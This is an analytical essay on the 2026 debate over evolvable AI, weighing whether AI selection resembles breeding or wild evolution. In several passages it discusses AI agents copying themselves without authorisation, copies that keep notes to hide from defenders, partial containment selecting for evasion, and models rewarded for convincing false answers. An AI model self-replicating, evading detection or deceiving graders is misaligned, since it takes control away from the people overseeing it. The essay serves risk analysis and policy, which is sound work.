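In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The researchers distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

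Tierra, an early example of an ecosystem, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Tierra ran in a sealed environment, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think current AI research is getting closer to an open ecosystem, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right about this system, which is much more like a breeding programme than like Tierra.

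The three also warn that breeding itself could go wrong. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands and use the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer comparison, although training and a badly designed test explain their behaviour better than evolution does.

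In July 2026, *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports this, because a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 300 failures in a million uses.

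Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?* that this is a risk, but says breeders have always had to judge animals by appearance and behaviour. That answers the claim that AI is a special case, but doesn't make the rare failures less serious. A breeder's mistake usually affects one litter, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of a faulty model before anyone finds the fault.

### Who controls copying

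Boudry and Friederich's description fits closed models such as Claude and GPT well, because their developers decide which versions to train and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

The description fits open models less well. In a passage that Boudry quotes from the April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that anyone can copy and modify an open model or an agent's template at little cost. No single breeder can recall a bad version once thousands of people have downloaded it. But a person still has to start most of these copies and pay for the computers they run on, so control over copying has spread to many people but has not passed to the AI systems.

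Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing Air and colleagues' experiment as a case of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation. But those agents were following instructions, so the experiment shows that AI systems can copy themselves, not that a population has started to reproduce on its own. For now, AI is better described as "domesticated" than "feral", the term for domestic animals that have gone wild. That could change fairly suddenly, since it would take only one lineage that could find its own computers and stay on them.

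### Whether many choosers amount to blind selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that others can later undo a developer's choices. They think this looks more like ecology than farming, because even if a company selects for obedience, social media platforms may prefer AI systems that hold people's attention, criminals may prefer ones that get past filters, and buyers may prefer whatever reaches the market first.

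Boudry replies that selection still counts as breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe. He adds that people with different tastes will select for different traits in AI, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that every AI system will end up selfish. If criminals breed an AI system for fraud, the harm comes from what the criminals want.

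This is convincing for traits that people choose on purpose, but people can also select for a trait they never notice. Suppose departments at the university keep whichever research agent finishes soonest, and the fastest agents are those that create the most helpers. The departments are deliberately selecting for speed, but they are also selecting for creating more helpers without intending to. Darwin called a similar process unconscious selection, in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best.

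Users' different tastes don't protect against this if the hidden trait helps with nearly everything. One department may want short reviews and another long ones, but both want them quickly, so both select for more helpers. Boudry's comparison with dogs therefore works for traits on which users disagree, but much less well for traits that every user rewards by accident. Unlike a wild ecosystem, however, the university can notice the helpers on its computing bill and change the rules.

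Boudry also argues that a language model in use gains nothing from deception in the way an animal can. A moth whose wings mimic something dangerous leaves more offspring if the disguise works, but a model's future copies, he says, don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is less clear for a model whose answers help to train its successor. If graders reward a false answer because it sounds convincing, and engineers train the next model on high-scoring answers, successful deception affects what the next model inherits.

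### Whether partial containment breeds resistance

The two sides agree most about what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI would select for the ability to get around it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and ten of them have notes that help them hide. Each week, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then double in number.

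| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,990 | 10 |
| After week 1 | about 20,000 | about 10 |
| After week 2 | about 400 | about 10 |
| After week 3 | about 8 | about 10 |

After three weeks, defenders have reduced the population by more than 99.99%. But more than half of the remaining copies can hide, and the same method can no longer reduce their number. If the defenders stopped, the population would grow back and most of it would be resistant.

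Natural selection can favour copies that evade detection only if copies differ in ways their descendants inherit. If every copy had the same weights and instructions and kept no notes, none would be better at hiding than the others, and a method that reliably detected one would detect them all. Agents that keep notes or rewrite their own instructions are therefore a greater concern for defenders than exact copies. Defenders can also use several detection methods at once, since a copy that can hide from one may not be able to hide from another.

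Safety tests can have a similar effect during breeding. If 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a dangerous habit and tests catch 80 of them, the share with the habit falls from 10% to about 2%. The tests are worth doing, but the 20 remaining models with the habit are all ones the tests missed. Boudry and Friederich reply that evolved deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Such deception would be more likely if developers kept using the same tests and built each model from the previous one.

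The sides disagree about how bad an outbreak would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and thinks well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the others. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the April paper from Szathmáry's institute, is much more pessimistic, warning that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would eventually take some that people can't live without. It adds that a replicator doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the animals it infects.

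The history of computer viruses is only moderately reassuring, because most viruses can't change their methods unless a person rewrites them, whereas the AI worms in June's experiment could adapt. Still, the evidence so far doesn't suggest that such agents would defeat every defence permanently, and an outbreak could do great damage without threatening humanity's survival.

### Banning self-replicating agents

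Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also say AI reproduction must stay under complete central human control. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks this principle often does harm because it ignores the benefits people lose by rejecting a technology. For example, he blames opposition to nuclear power for deaths from air pollution. He supports the ban anyway because he thinks millions of generations of uncontrolled copying and competition would be dangerous.

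Boudry's objection is stronger against the demand for complete central control than against the ban. Central control would restrict open models, which many people use for ordinary purposes, and it is too late to apply it to models people have already downloaded. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would interfere with much less legitimate use, since very few legitimate tasks need an agent that spreads to other people's computers. Boudry also thinks it would be hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble, which is a reason to ban them all rather than try to pick out the dangerous ones.

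Any ban needs a definition of a self-replicating agent. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers check a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something creates variation, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores or sales.
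- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud account.

The university's research agent has all five features on the checklist. It starts helpers, keeps notes, revises its instructions, competes for the departments' approval and searches the web. The checklist is therefore better for deciding which systems to examine more closely than for defining which to ban.

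Rana and Singh propose more useful limits on release. Agents could not obtain cloud computers by themselves or deploy new versions of themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its owner could cancel, and developers would keep records of its ancestry and test whether it still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Under these rules, the research agent could keep its helpers and notes, but a person would have to approve the version that takes over in the autumn.

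These measures would mainly prevent accidents and give companies a clear rule to follow. They would not stop a criminal who wanted to release a self-replicating agent. If that agent descended from a legitimate one, though, the ancestry records of legitimate agents could help investigators work out where it came from.
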